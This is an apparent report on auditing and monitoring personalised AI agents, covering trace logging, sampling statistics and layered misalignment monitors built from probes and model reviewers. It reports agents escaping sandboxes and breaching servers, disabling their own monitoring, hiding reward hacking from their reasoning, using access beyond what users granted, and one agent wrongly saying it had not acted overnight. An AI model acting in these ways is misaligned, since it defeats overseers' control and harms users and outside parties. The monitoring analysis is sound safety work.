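The last 1,101 judgements compared personalised answers with generic ones. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better, and every model judge gave higher scores than they did. Several models scored an answer higher just for mentioning a fact about the user, which made no difference to the annotators. These inflated scores are stronger evidence against model judges than the low correlation between model and human ratings. The best model's ratings correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.37, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at just 0.33.

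The annotators were also judging on behalf of users they didn't know. They could tell whether a conversation supported the claim that a user was learning French, but only the user knew whether the claim was true. Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally be the judge.

### Users who have not decided yet

Even the user may not know what they want when the agent acts. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting failures Fantasia interactions, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and it floods the room. In these interactions, the user phrases a vague aim as an order, and the system treats the order as complete and makes decisions the user had not yet thought about.

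Jo and colleagues propose a measure for each of three ways this can go wrong. Premature execution means acting before the user's intention has formed:

M_prem = Σ e_t × (1 − c_t) × B_t

At each turn t, e_t is how firmly the agent commits to one course (from 0 to 1), c_t is how clear the user is about the goal, and B_t is how much revision follows. The turn's score is e_t × (1 − c_t) × B_t. Suppose an agent commits at 0.9 to a holiday plan that then takes five revisions. If the user's clarity was 0.2, the turn scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. If it was 0.9, the turn scores only 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, because haste probably didn't cause the revisions.

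False satisfaction is a good impression that fades:

M_false = max(s_T − s_(T+Δ), 0)

If a user rates the plan 9 out of 10 at the end of the session and 6 a month later, the score is 3, the difference between the two ratings. Anchoring, the pull of an early suggestion on later thinking, is measured by a weighted sum of how similar the final result is to each of the system's outputs along the way.

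The paper proposes these formulas without testing them, and they can give misleading scores. The premature execution score is zero when a user accepts a bad plan without revising it, and the anchoring score is high when an early suggestion was right. False satisfaction is the most promising measure for agents because their users keep coming back and could answer a short question a month later, although a lower rating may only mean that circumstances changed.

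Jo and colleagues also describe a trade-off between the harm from a mistake and the burden of asking for more information, such as the user's impatience. If a wrong purchase takes half an hour to undo and a question takes half a minute, an agent that can remove the doubt by asking should do so whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 60. The threshold is lower for sending an email that can't be unsent.

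An auditor can judge an agent even when the user had not decided what they wanted. Annica Benning may not have known which swimsuit she wanted, or whether she wanted one at all. The agent still went wrong, because it made a decision that she had asked it to leave open.

### One person with conflicting aims

Other users know what they want, but want different things at different times. *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an MIT working paper by Schrage, builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person's present and future selves play a game against each other. For example, someone on a diet may plan to lose weight but want ice cream at midnight. An agent that follows whatever the user currently asks for would help them get the ice cream, against their own plan.

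In Schrage's main example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal that costs over 5% more. At 11pm, the same executive tells it to push through a renewal that exceeds this limit. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the limit and that the executive has asked for an exception, and shows the executive the conflict instead of silently obeying or refusing. For important decisions, it also asks what has changed since the executive set the rule.

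Schrage suggests ways to measure such conflicts over time. The deference rate is the share of an agent's recommendations that the user accepts unchanged, so an executive who revises one of seventeen has a rate of 94%. Commitment drift is the gap between the plan on record and what happened. Schrage compares both to a heart rate, which can prompt an examination but is not a diagnosis. A high deference rate could equally mean that the user is an expert with a well-tuned agent or that the user is too tired to read the recommendations.

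One objection is that the later instruction may be the better one. The supplier might cut off service at midnight, and an agent that held the executive to last spring's rule would then do harm. Schrage answers that the earlier rule deserves weight because the executive made it deliberately and away from the pressure of the moment, but that it remains open to revision. He has no data on whether people would tolerate such an agent, and concedes that many would prefer one that just does things. His example still provides a workable test for measurement. An agent fails if it overrides a standing limit without mentioning it, but not if it points out the limit and then follows a clear decision to lift it.

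### A standard in three layers

A reviewer can combine this evidence by examining each action in three steps, starting with the most certain.

The first step is to compare the agent's action with explicit limits: the request itself, standing instructions and permissions in force at the time. A breach counts as a failure unless the user knowingly lifted the limit. Software can check many of these limits.

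The user might still have refused an action within those limits. The second step is therefore to infer the user's preferences from corrections, past choices and interviews, preferably using evidence that the agent did not write. If the evidence is conflicting or insufficient, the reviewer should ask the user or record the case as undecided. If the user had not yet chosen a goal, the reviewer should ask whether the agent left the decision open.

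Third parties' interests are checked last, but the user cannot waive them. A third party's complaint could rest on a law, a published rule, an existing booking or a reasonable expectation of privacy. These grounds do not settle disputes such as Amazon's with Meta, where the fairness of the rule is in question.

Applied to the four reported failures, on the facts that their users and the press gave, the steps lead to different places:

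| Case | Explicit limits | User's preferences | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac's bank balances | No breach on record | Failed: he thought work and personal matters were separate | No complaint reported |
| Robb's address | No breach on record | Failed: he expected the agent to ask first | No complaint reported |
| Benning's bikini | Failed: she asked only to see options | Failed | No complaint reported |
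| The search for a Resy table | No breach reported | Probably met | Failed: Resy bars unapproved bots |

A company that checked only explicit limits would have found one of the four failures. It can use the layers to establish that a result was unacceptable, then use the comparison with a more competent agent to distinguish misalignment from error.

Reporting the undecided cases separately shows how much they could change the result. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 random tasks and finds that two broke an explicit limit, nine others went against the user's wishes, one more harmed an outsider, and 50 were undecided. The share of unacceptable results in the sample is between 1.2% and 6.2%. If the company asks the 50 users and ten say they would have refused, the figure becomes 2.2%, nearly twice the 1.2% it would have reported by counting every undecided case as a success.

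## What has to be recorded

To judge a task in this way, a reviewer has to know what the agent did, what its user had told it, and what the user had allowed it to do at that point. The result alone rarely shows this. A restaurant booking looks the same whether the agent found a free table or cancelled a stranger's reservation to create one.

AI agents have one advantage over human assistants here, because developers can design them to produce detailed records of their activities automatically (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). But developers have to decide beforehand what to record, because nobody can record a missing detail afterwards.

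### What a score leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test that reports only results is not credible. A score can misstate an agent's ability, for instance because the agent found the answers online or the test was faulty. It can also fail to predict how the agent will perform in real work, and it can hide harmful actions the agent took on the way to a correct result.

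Their evidence for hidden harm includes a finding that nearly 40% of web agents' successful tasks broke a policy. The figure comes from Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, who gave three agents 375 tasks in business software along with written policies, such as asking before deleting a customer's record. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The share of completed tasks that broke at least one was therefore

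(24.3 − 15.0) ÷ 24.3 ≈ 38%

These agents are old by 2026 standards, so the figure is weak evidence of current failure rates. It also depends on the number of policies, which averaged about eight per task. An agent that broke each of eight policies 6% of the time, independently, would break at least one in 39% of tasks. In the benchmark, the share of tasks completed without a breach fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with five or more. The chance of a breach also rises as a user adds standing instructions.

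Kirgis and colleagues also examined logs from 13 models on the airline version of τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that required a cancellation the airline's policy forbade. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the logs, customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often.

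One objection is that a company would need AI judges to read so many logs, and these judges make mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, but only 23 were among the 25 that the researchers identified by hand. Even two teams of people disagreed about nine tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible, but with error rates like these, a person should still check what the judge finds. Reviewers depend on the log even more after deployment, because there is no answer key as there is for the tests in the paper.

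### The fields of a trace

A trace for a personalised agent has to cover the user's configuration as well as the agent's actions. These fields would give a reviewer most of what the three steps require:

| Field | What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, its user, the session, and the person, schedule or other agent that started the task | Whether the user asked for the task at all |
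| Model | The exact version that produced each output | Whether behaviour changed with an update |
| Instructions | The company's prompt, the user's standing instructions and the request | Whether the agent broke an explicit limit |
| Memory | Every entry the agent retrieved, added, changed or deleted | Whether a summary lost a condition |
| Permissions | What each one allows, who granted it, when, and when it expires | Whether the agent had access, and by whose choice |
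| Reasoning | Any text the model produced before it acted | Which alternatives the agent considered |
| Tool calls | Arguments, results and errors, with times | What information the agent had when it acted |
| Approvals | The question as the user saw it, the answer, and whether it covers one action or all similar ones | What the user agreed to |
| Changes | Messages sent, money spent and files altered, with recipients and the outside service's reference number | Who was affected and whether anyone can undo it |

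The permissions field has to include the agent's device permissions as well as its own settings. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* describes a Reuters investigation in which Muse read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although nobody had connected Signal to it. On Android phones, Muse used its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot tools that the user had allowed during setup. A record that listed only connected apps would have omitted both kinds of access.

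The same investigation shows why a trace needs to record the source of every piece of information. A Meta employee reported that Muse had interrupted a discussion of fishing conditions with what it presented as his balances at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never given it any bank details. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, but Reuters could not establish whether these figures were invented or belonged to another user. A complete trace would show which. If a tool result or memory entry contained the balances, the trace would identify the account they came from. If they first appeared in the model's own output, the model had invented them.

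Records of approvals need similar detail. An entry that read only "approved" would make Matt Robb's case look simple, whereas a copy of the screen would show whether "allow always" appeared next to his address. In the case of Annica Benning's bikini, the trace would show whether the software had wrongly recorded an approval.

### Dated versions of the configuration

A trace should include a copy of the user's settings from when the agent acted, because settings change. Shane Mac disabled all his personal connections after his bank balances appeared in Slack, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*. Anyone who inspected his settings the next day would have found agents that could not have caused the leak.

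The company therefore has to keep every version of the configuration, with its date, and put the version number in every trace. It can store the original configuration and a dated list of changes rather than a full copy of each version, then rebuild any past version by applying the changes up to that version's date. For the user who avoided morning meetings while her daughter was in hospital, the list would contain the original instruction and the date on which a summary dropped the condition.

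A saved version also lets a tester look for causes. The tester could run Robb's task again with his configuration as it was that day, then with "allow always" changed to "allow one time". Each version would need many runs. The tester would also need the old model, which the company may have withdrawn, and the saved results of each tool call, since inboxes and websites will have changed. Even then, once the agent takes a step it did not take originally, the tester has to simulate the result because none was saved.

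### The bank-balance leak as a trace

Press reports give different explanations of Mac's leak. In Mint, Mac blamed similar chat names and an ambiguous instruction. Heute, citing the technology site t3n, reported that the finance agent was supposed to send a monthly summary to Mac alone. It had no access to Slack but could message an agent that did. That second agent posted the report in the executives' channel because the finance agent's title was "CFO". Other executives could see the post for about two hours. The agent later told Mac, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period", which describes the mistake but doesn't give its cause.

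The trace below is an illustrative reconstruction, not a record from Grok Bot. The two agents, their access, the monthly summary and the post come from the press reports. The search for a channel, the times, the wording, the channel names and the number of members are invented. "Permitted audience" means the people who are allowed to see the information.

| Time | Agent | Event | Recipients | Permitted audience |
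|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | Personal CFO | A schedule starts the task "send Shane his monthly summary" | None yet | Mac |
| 08:00:04 | Personal CFO | Reads the balances, using read-only access that Mac granted | None yet | Mac |
| 08:00:20 | Personal CFO | Asks the other agent to "deliver the CFO summary" | Chief of Staff | Mac |
| 08:00:31 | Chief of Staff | Searches Slack and finds "shane-exec" and "shared-exec" | None yet | Mac |
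| 08:00:35 | Chief of Staff | Prepares a post to "shared-exec", using Mac's permission to post; requests no approval | Mac and eight colleagues | Mac |
| 08:00:36 | Chief of Staff | Slack publishes the post | Mac and eight colleagues | Mac |

The recipients field would have revealed the wrong audience at 08:00:35, before the post went out. It has to list the people in the channel, because the name "shared-exec" alone looks plausible. The software also has to compare that list with the permitted audience, since posting to nine people is normal for an agent that works in Slack. If R is the set of people who would receive a message and A is the set who may see its contents, the software should send the message only if

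R ⊆ A

which means that everyone in R is also in A. Here R contains nine people and A contains one, so the software would hold the post and ask Mac. When a message combines several sources, A includes only the people who may see all of them.

The hard part is keeping A attached to the information when one agent passes it to another. The second agent receives text, and nothing in a bare number marks it as a private bank balance. The software could attach the label "Mac only" to everything the first agent writes after it reads the bank account. This is safe, but a later note about dinner would carry the same label and prompt a needless question. Somebody also has to choose A. Allowing only the owner is a sensible default for a bank account but would make a shared calendar useless.

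The trace would also help decide between the two explanations. If the agent found two similar names and picked the wrong one, the leak was probably an error. If it reasoned that a CFO's report belonged with the executives, it would have chosen their channel however good it was at matching names, and the leak would be much closer to misalignment.

### Records in several places

The company that runs an agent may not have a complete record of what the agent did. UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands* relays an Ars Technica report from November 2026 about NewCore, a company developing a gateway between agents and the accounts they use. Over five days, Grok Bot agents on two employees' laptops made 31 requests that no user had initiated, for access to calendars, email, Slack and GitHub. The requests appeared in the gateway's logs but not in Grok Bot's own. When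 one employee asked about the requests, the agent checked twice and replied that it had not worked overnight.

NewCore has a commercial interest in showing that agents need a gateway. But it says Grok Bot's support team confirmed that the agent is designed to check connected services for tasks periodically. If so, the requests were not a malfunction, and the failure was in how they were recorded. Some of the trace should therefore come from software that the agent cannot bypass or edit, not just from the agent's own account of what it did.

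Even with good logs, the evidence may be split between companies. The model provider has the text that went into and out of the model. The app maker has the configuration and approvals, and the bank or shop the agent deals with knows what changed in its own system. OpenAI is both model provider and app maker for its dots, but a startup that rents a model is only the app maker. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that these parties do not share their data.

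Records from the app and the services it calls would be easier to combine if they shared a trace number. The app would create the number when a task starts and send it with every request, and each service would store it with its own record. An investigator could then put the records in order without matching them by time and content. That matching would be slow for an agent that queries a booking service hundreds of times an hour.

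Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* explains that a bot can wake another by sending it a message, and that the second bot may reply later. The second bot's trace should also identify the message that woke it. If one agent delegates to three others, and each new agent does the same for three more rounds, a single request involves 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. Without a record of which message woke each agent, any of the delegated work could look like work that nobody requested.

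The record should also show whose permissions each agent used. In Heute's account, the finance agent had no access to Slack but reached it by asking an agent that did. If each trace had listed only that agent's own permissions, both traces would have looked correct.

### What logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not afford to keep and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They give no storage figures, so the ones here are assumptions to illustrate the source of the cost. If a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 8 kilobytes of text (about 2,000 tokens), the record of one task takes up 400 kilobytes. A million users running 20 tasks each per day would produce 8 terabytes a day.

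The total depends heavily on how the software stores the text. A model normally receives the whole history again at each step, so saving its full input every time would take

8 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 10,200 kilobytes

per task, about 25 times as much. A company can avoid this by saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards, although screenshots would add a good deal.

Reading the traces probably costs more than storing them. At 100,000 tokens per task, a model would have to process 2 trillion tokens a day to read every trace once. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-risk uses. They compare this with network security, where companies coped with heavy traffic by logging, for example, one packet of data in 1,000.

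To adapt that method for agents, a company should sample whole tasks, because one random step explains very little about a task, whereas a random packet shows something about where traffic is going. The company could also keep a compact record of every task, with the version numbers, tools, recipients, approvals and changes. At 10 kilobytes each, these records would take a fortieth of the space of the full text. If the company kept only one task in 1,000 and no compact records, it would almost certainly have no trace of a single leak like Mac's.

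Sampling by risk also distorts failure rates unless the company records how likely it was to keep each task. Suppose a fleet completes 1,000 high-risk tasks and 99,000 low-risk ones. The company examines all the high-risk tasks and finds 20 failures, then examines 1% of the low-risk tasks and finds three. Each of those three represents about 100 tasks, so the estimated total is

20 + 3 × 100 = 320

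or 0.32% of all tasks. Dividing the 23 observed failures by the 1,990 examined tasks would give 1.2%, nearly four times as high. The estimate is still rough, because three failures are very few. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 900.

Deciding which tasks are high-risk is difficult because the risk can depend on what information passes between agents. Reading a bank balance changes nothing, and posting in a work channel is routine, so a company that rated each of Mac's agents separately might have rated both low-risk. The rating, like the permitted audience, has to stay with the information as it passes from one agent to the next. A company that deletes low-risk traces after a month would also lose the record of what caused any failure that began with a memory written more than a month earlier. Keeping the configuration's change list for longer could reduce that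 loss, within the limits set by privacy and any legal duties to keep logs.

### Shared formats and identifiers

Companies can combine their records only if the records describe the same things in the same way. The main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines field names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the software requested and the model that answered. A company could store the user's configuration number in the agent's version field.

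These conventions would need additions to produce the trace described above. They define no fields for permissions, who granted them, or approvals. The fields for instructions and messages, including any tool-call arguments and results within those messages, are optional and carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The warning is reasonable, but a company that left these fields off could have a valid record of Mac's leak that did not show who received the information.

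The format was also still changing in 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June, where they now also cover memory operations and planning. They were still marked as in development and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Each trace should therefore include its format version, because a search for only the new name will miss older records.

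A shared log format helps the companies that hold the logs, but an outsider such as Resy sees only the requests that reach it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) addresses this by assessing agent identifiers alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. The other party can use an agent identifier to see whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Identifiers extend the idea of a watermark, which shows that AI produced a text or image, to actions such as making a booking. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments support identifiers that also show which developer is accountable.

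With such an identifier, Resy could have contacted Instinct about the constant searches, or slowed its agents down, before banning a customer. OpenTelemetry's agent identifier does not make this possible by itself, because it is a field in a company's own records. Developers also have a reason not to identify their agents to outsiders. Amazon blocked Muse, and a shop that can recognise every agent can block them all. Voluntary identifiers may therefore be missing where outsiders most need them.

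## How running agents are monitored for misaligned behaviour

A fleet of a million agents can produce 20 million traces a day, far more than people could read. Companies therefore use monitors, usually other AI models, to pick out the few that a person should examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes one such system, which passes suspicious activity through a series of increasingly expensive checks before it alerts anyone. OpenAI built the system mainly to watch agents inside the company, but bad behaviour is rare and therefore difficult to detect in any large fleet.

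### Why one check is not enough

Suppose a fleet of agents takes 10 million actions a day and one in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, is bad. A monitor with 95% recall flags 950 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless actions. About 1% of the 100,940 flagged actions are therefore bad. At ten minutes per flag, the company would need about 2,100 people working eight hours a day to review them.

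The company can instead run another check only on the flagged actions. If the new check has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 95% of the real cases but only 1% of the false alarms. Forty people could then review the remaining actions.

| Checks in a row | Flags left | Real cases among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100,940 | 950 | 0.9% | 95% |
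| Two | 1,902 | 902 | 47% | 90% |
| Three | 867 | 857 | 99% | 86% |

Precision rises so quickly because each check multiplies the odds that a flagged action is bad by

recall ÷ false-positive rate = 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95

The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105 after one check, 0.9 to 1 after two and 86 to 1 after three.

Recall falls at the same time, because every check must flag a bad action before it reaches a person. With three checks, the company misses 143 of the 1,000 bad actions. Later checks can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped, so it makes sense to set the first check to catch nearly every bad action and let later checks remove the false alarms.

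The 47% precision depends heavily on the two checks making independent mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the original false alarms comes from an action that would look suspicious to anyone who read the same text. The second check would also flag all 9,999 of these, plus about 900 of the other false alarms, and precision would fall to about 8%. Two models that read the same transcript could easily share mistakes, so an extra check is more useful if it uses different evidence.

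### From internal signals to a human alert

Each stage of OpenAI's system adds evidence that the previous stage did not have.

| Stage | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Screen activity cheaply |
| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Look for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated tests |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, and results of code run in isolation | Reconstruct what happened |
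| Comparison with other records | Network logs, other system data and past incidents | Check the transcript and decide whether to alert someone |
| Human responder | The collected evidence and the affected systems | Confirm the problem and contain it |

As a model processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In the simplest kind, it multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

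score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag. This takes very little computing, because the model has already produced the activations and the probe does not have to write text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) provides some evidence from outside OpenAI that probes can work. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found that a clear signal in the activations accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect it in real time. But an agent that misunderstands its user might not produce this signal. Nothing in Matt Robb's account suggests that Muse was cheating when it sent out his address.

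According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Two kinds of activity skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding good results, and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For both, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much an agent could do in one long turn before being checked.

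The reviewer receives the same context the agent had when it acted, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains. This prevents some false alarms, because an action can look strange to a reviewer who hasn't seen the instruction that called for it. But the reviewer will lack anything the agent had forgotten.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the transcripts from before each summary and write code to examine the evidence. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and for alignment. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying, even when it poses no immediate danger. A company with personalised agents would need both. The agents that leaked Shane Mac's bank balances,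 for example, used access he had given them, so a search for break-ins could have found nothing wrong.

For the most sensitive work, OpenAI then compares the transcript with records from outside the conversation. This comparison could expose discrepancies such as Grok Bot's 31 unprompted requests for access, which appeared in a gateway's logs but not in Grok Bot's own. Where OpenAI skips this comparison, the security investigator can alert people directly.

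High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only when OpenAI has paging switched on. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to page responders around the clock about everything. Only alerts about frontier training can go out at any hour. Alerts about other activity go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex use. If work stops at 6pm on Friday and resumes at 9am on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours. The blog thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who warns that people tire of reading false or minor alerts and stop looking. Low precision can therefore also reduce recall, if responders start to dismiss real cases along with false ones.

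### What the random sample is for

If the later stages examined only what the probes flag, any failure the probes missed would go unexamined. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Suppose a new kind of failure occurs 100 times and the probes miss every case. The chance that the 5% sample includes at least one is

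1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of detection would be only 18%. Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling at that rate, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That part included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

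A random sample also lets a company estimate how many bad actions its probes miss. In the fleet with 1,000 bad actions a day, suppose the probes catch 99% of the bad actions. They miss ten a day, and the 5% sample includes one of these about every two days. Over 30 days, the sample might include 15. Each represents 20 missed actions, so the company would estimate that the probes missed 300 over the month and caught 29,700. Because this estimate is based on only 15 cases, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 490.

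The company could badly overestimate how many bad actions the probes miss if it counted the reviewer's flags without checking them. The sample would contain about 450,000 actions a day, and a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 4,500 of them. Multiplying by 20 to scale up from the sample would give an estimate of 90,000 missed bad actions a day instead of ten. An investigator therefore has to confirm or reject each flag in the sample before the company counts it.

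A failure that the reviewer also misses would still count as zero. If summaries had dropped a condition from a user's instruction, as with the ban on morning meetings, a reviewer with the same context would conclude that the agent had followed its memory correctly. The investigator could read the original conversation, but nothing would have prompted it to. To catch failures like this, a company would have to send some randomly chosen tasks straight to the investigator, with the user's whole history.

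### What the checks cost

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the compute needed to run models by roughly 20% where it was used, though it said the increase varied substantially between kinds of work (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026, quoted at length by thezvi).

Invented costs show how the early stages keep the total down. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much as the action it examines, a reviewer 50% and an investigator 500%. With the error rates used above, the probes would flag 10% of actions and the random sample would add 4.5%, so the reviewer would read 14.5% of the total. It would pass about 0.15% on to the investigator. Monitoring would then add

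0.1% + 0.145 × 50% + 0.0015 × 500% ≈ 8%

to the cost of running the agents, whereas having the reviewer read everything would add 50% before any investigation. Most of the 8% pays for the reviewer, so the cheapest improvement is a more accurate probe. Halving the probes' false-positive rate to 5% would bring the total down to about 5.5%.

Anthropic achieved a larger reduction in computing with the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests. An early version added about 23% to the computing needed, and a later one added about 1%. This suggests that OpenAI's 20% could fall, but the two tasks differ. Recognising a dangerous request rarely requires knowing what an agent did last week or which permissions its user granted.

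The choice of monitoring model also affects what the system catches. Diario TI reports that in OpenAI's own tests, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. A company testing another model as a monitor should therefore adapt the prompt to that model before comparing the results.

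### A replay and a live alert

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials there. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these evaluations. It later expanded its monitoring system and replayed the recorded behaviour through it. The new monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

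Responders who acted on such an alert would have had ample time to prevent the breach. But OpenAI strengthened its monitors because of this incident, so it already knew what they had to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. A monitor that flagged everything would have raised an alert even sooner in the replay, and the two times cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms the same settings would raise on an ordinary day.

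Even in a fair test, detecting one randomly chosen incident would be only weak evidence that the monitor works well. The calculation used for an agent's clean record gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the monitor's recall of only 5% after one detection and 22% after two in a row. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 95% would take 59 detections without a miss.

OpenAI's July post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a different kind of replay. OpenAI took a model that could work alone for very long periods and put it back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because the model ran afresh, it did not always repeat what it had done before.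 When a run raised no alert, someone had to read it to find out whether the monitor had missed something or the model had behaved well.

The September alert is better evidence because nobody had planned the event that triggered it. During a training run, a model exploited a fault in the network settings to reach the internet from an environment that should have been offline. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment.

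However, this happened in frontier training, where an alert can wake a responder at any hour. The company could also recognise the breach without knowing anyone's preferences, because the model was not supposed to reach the internet. Successful detections are more likely to become known than misses, so counting them cannot show what share of breaches monitoring catches. OpenAI's October post gave no detection rates for the system, according to Diario TI.

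### When reasoning stops being reliable evidence

The reviewer and the investigator both rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If training penalises a model for revealing incriminating thoughts there, it may learn to leave them out. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting their rewards while keeping this out of their reasoning. It also believes that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

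When a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the example in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, so the model gains nothing from hiding its intentions from the monitor. But training may then continue to reward the misbehaviour, so the company has to correct it in some other way, such as by fixing the task that rewarded cheating. A company that trains a shared model on its users' traces would face the same choice. If it removed every flagged trace, a higher proportion of the remaining traces would contain misbehaviour that its monitors could not detect.

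Agents may also interfere with monitoring more directly. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* relays OpenAI's report that agents weakened its monitoring in two cases in October 2026.

### From employees' agents to customers' agents

Seven months before it described the layered system, OpenAI had a simpler monitor for its employees' coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read an agent's tool use and reasoning after each session ended, then sent suspicious cases to people. A review after the session can explain a failure but cannot prevent it. It is also not obvious when a session ends for an always-on agent such as a dot. The newer system examines agents while they work, and its extra stages remove many false alarms before they reach a person.

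Most of what OpenAI disclosed in October concerned activity inside the company. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every internal environment with tools. A reduced version for customers covered tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. That version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Customers' privacy settings can limit how much context the monitor receives.

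Coverage had grown by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company monitors frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings". But the replay and the September alert tested the internal system, so they do not establish how well the customer version works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that internal use reflects its researchers' habits and that the findings may not apply elsewhere. It adds that when the company blocks an action, it cannot learn what the agent would have done next.

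It helps to make the user the last stage, because she is the person most likely to know what she wanted, but this works only if she rarely gets false alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a single check with a 1% false-positive rate would raise ten false alarms a day, and the user would probably start to dismiss them without reading. Requiring two such independent checks to flag an action before alerting her would reduce that to one false alarm every ten days, and requiring three would reduce it to about one every three years.

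A monitor can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with its accuracy. The Indian Express lists problems that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found with a monitor that reviews each action before an agent carries it out. The monitor's criteria might not cover a harmful action, or the software might never show it the action. The action might also escape detection, or a person might wrongly clear it after the monitor has flagged it. If each of these four steps works 95% of the time, independently, the whole process stops only

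0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of harmful actions. A company that reports only its monitor's recall on the cases it receives would say 95%.

### What this user authorised

OpenAI's internal monitors can apply many rules to every agent. For instance, no agent in training should break out of its sandbox. But no single rule can settle whether a personalised agent may spend store credit, because some users allow it and others don't.

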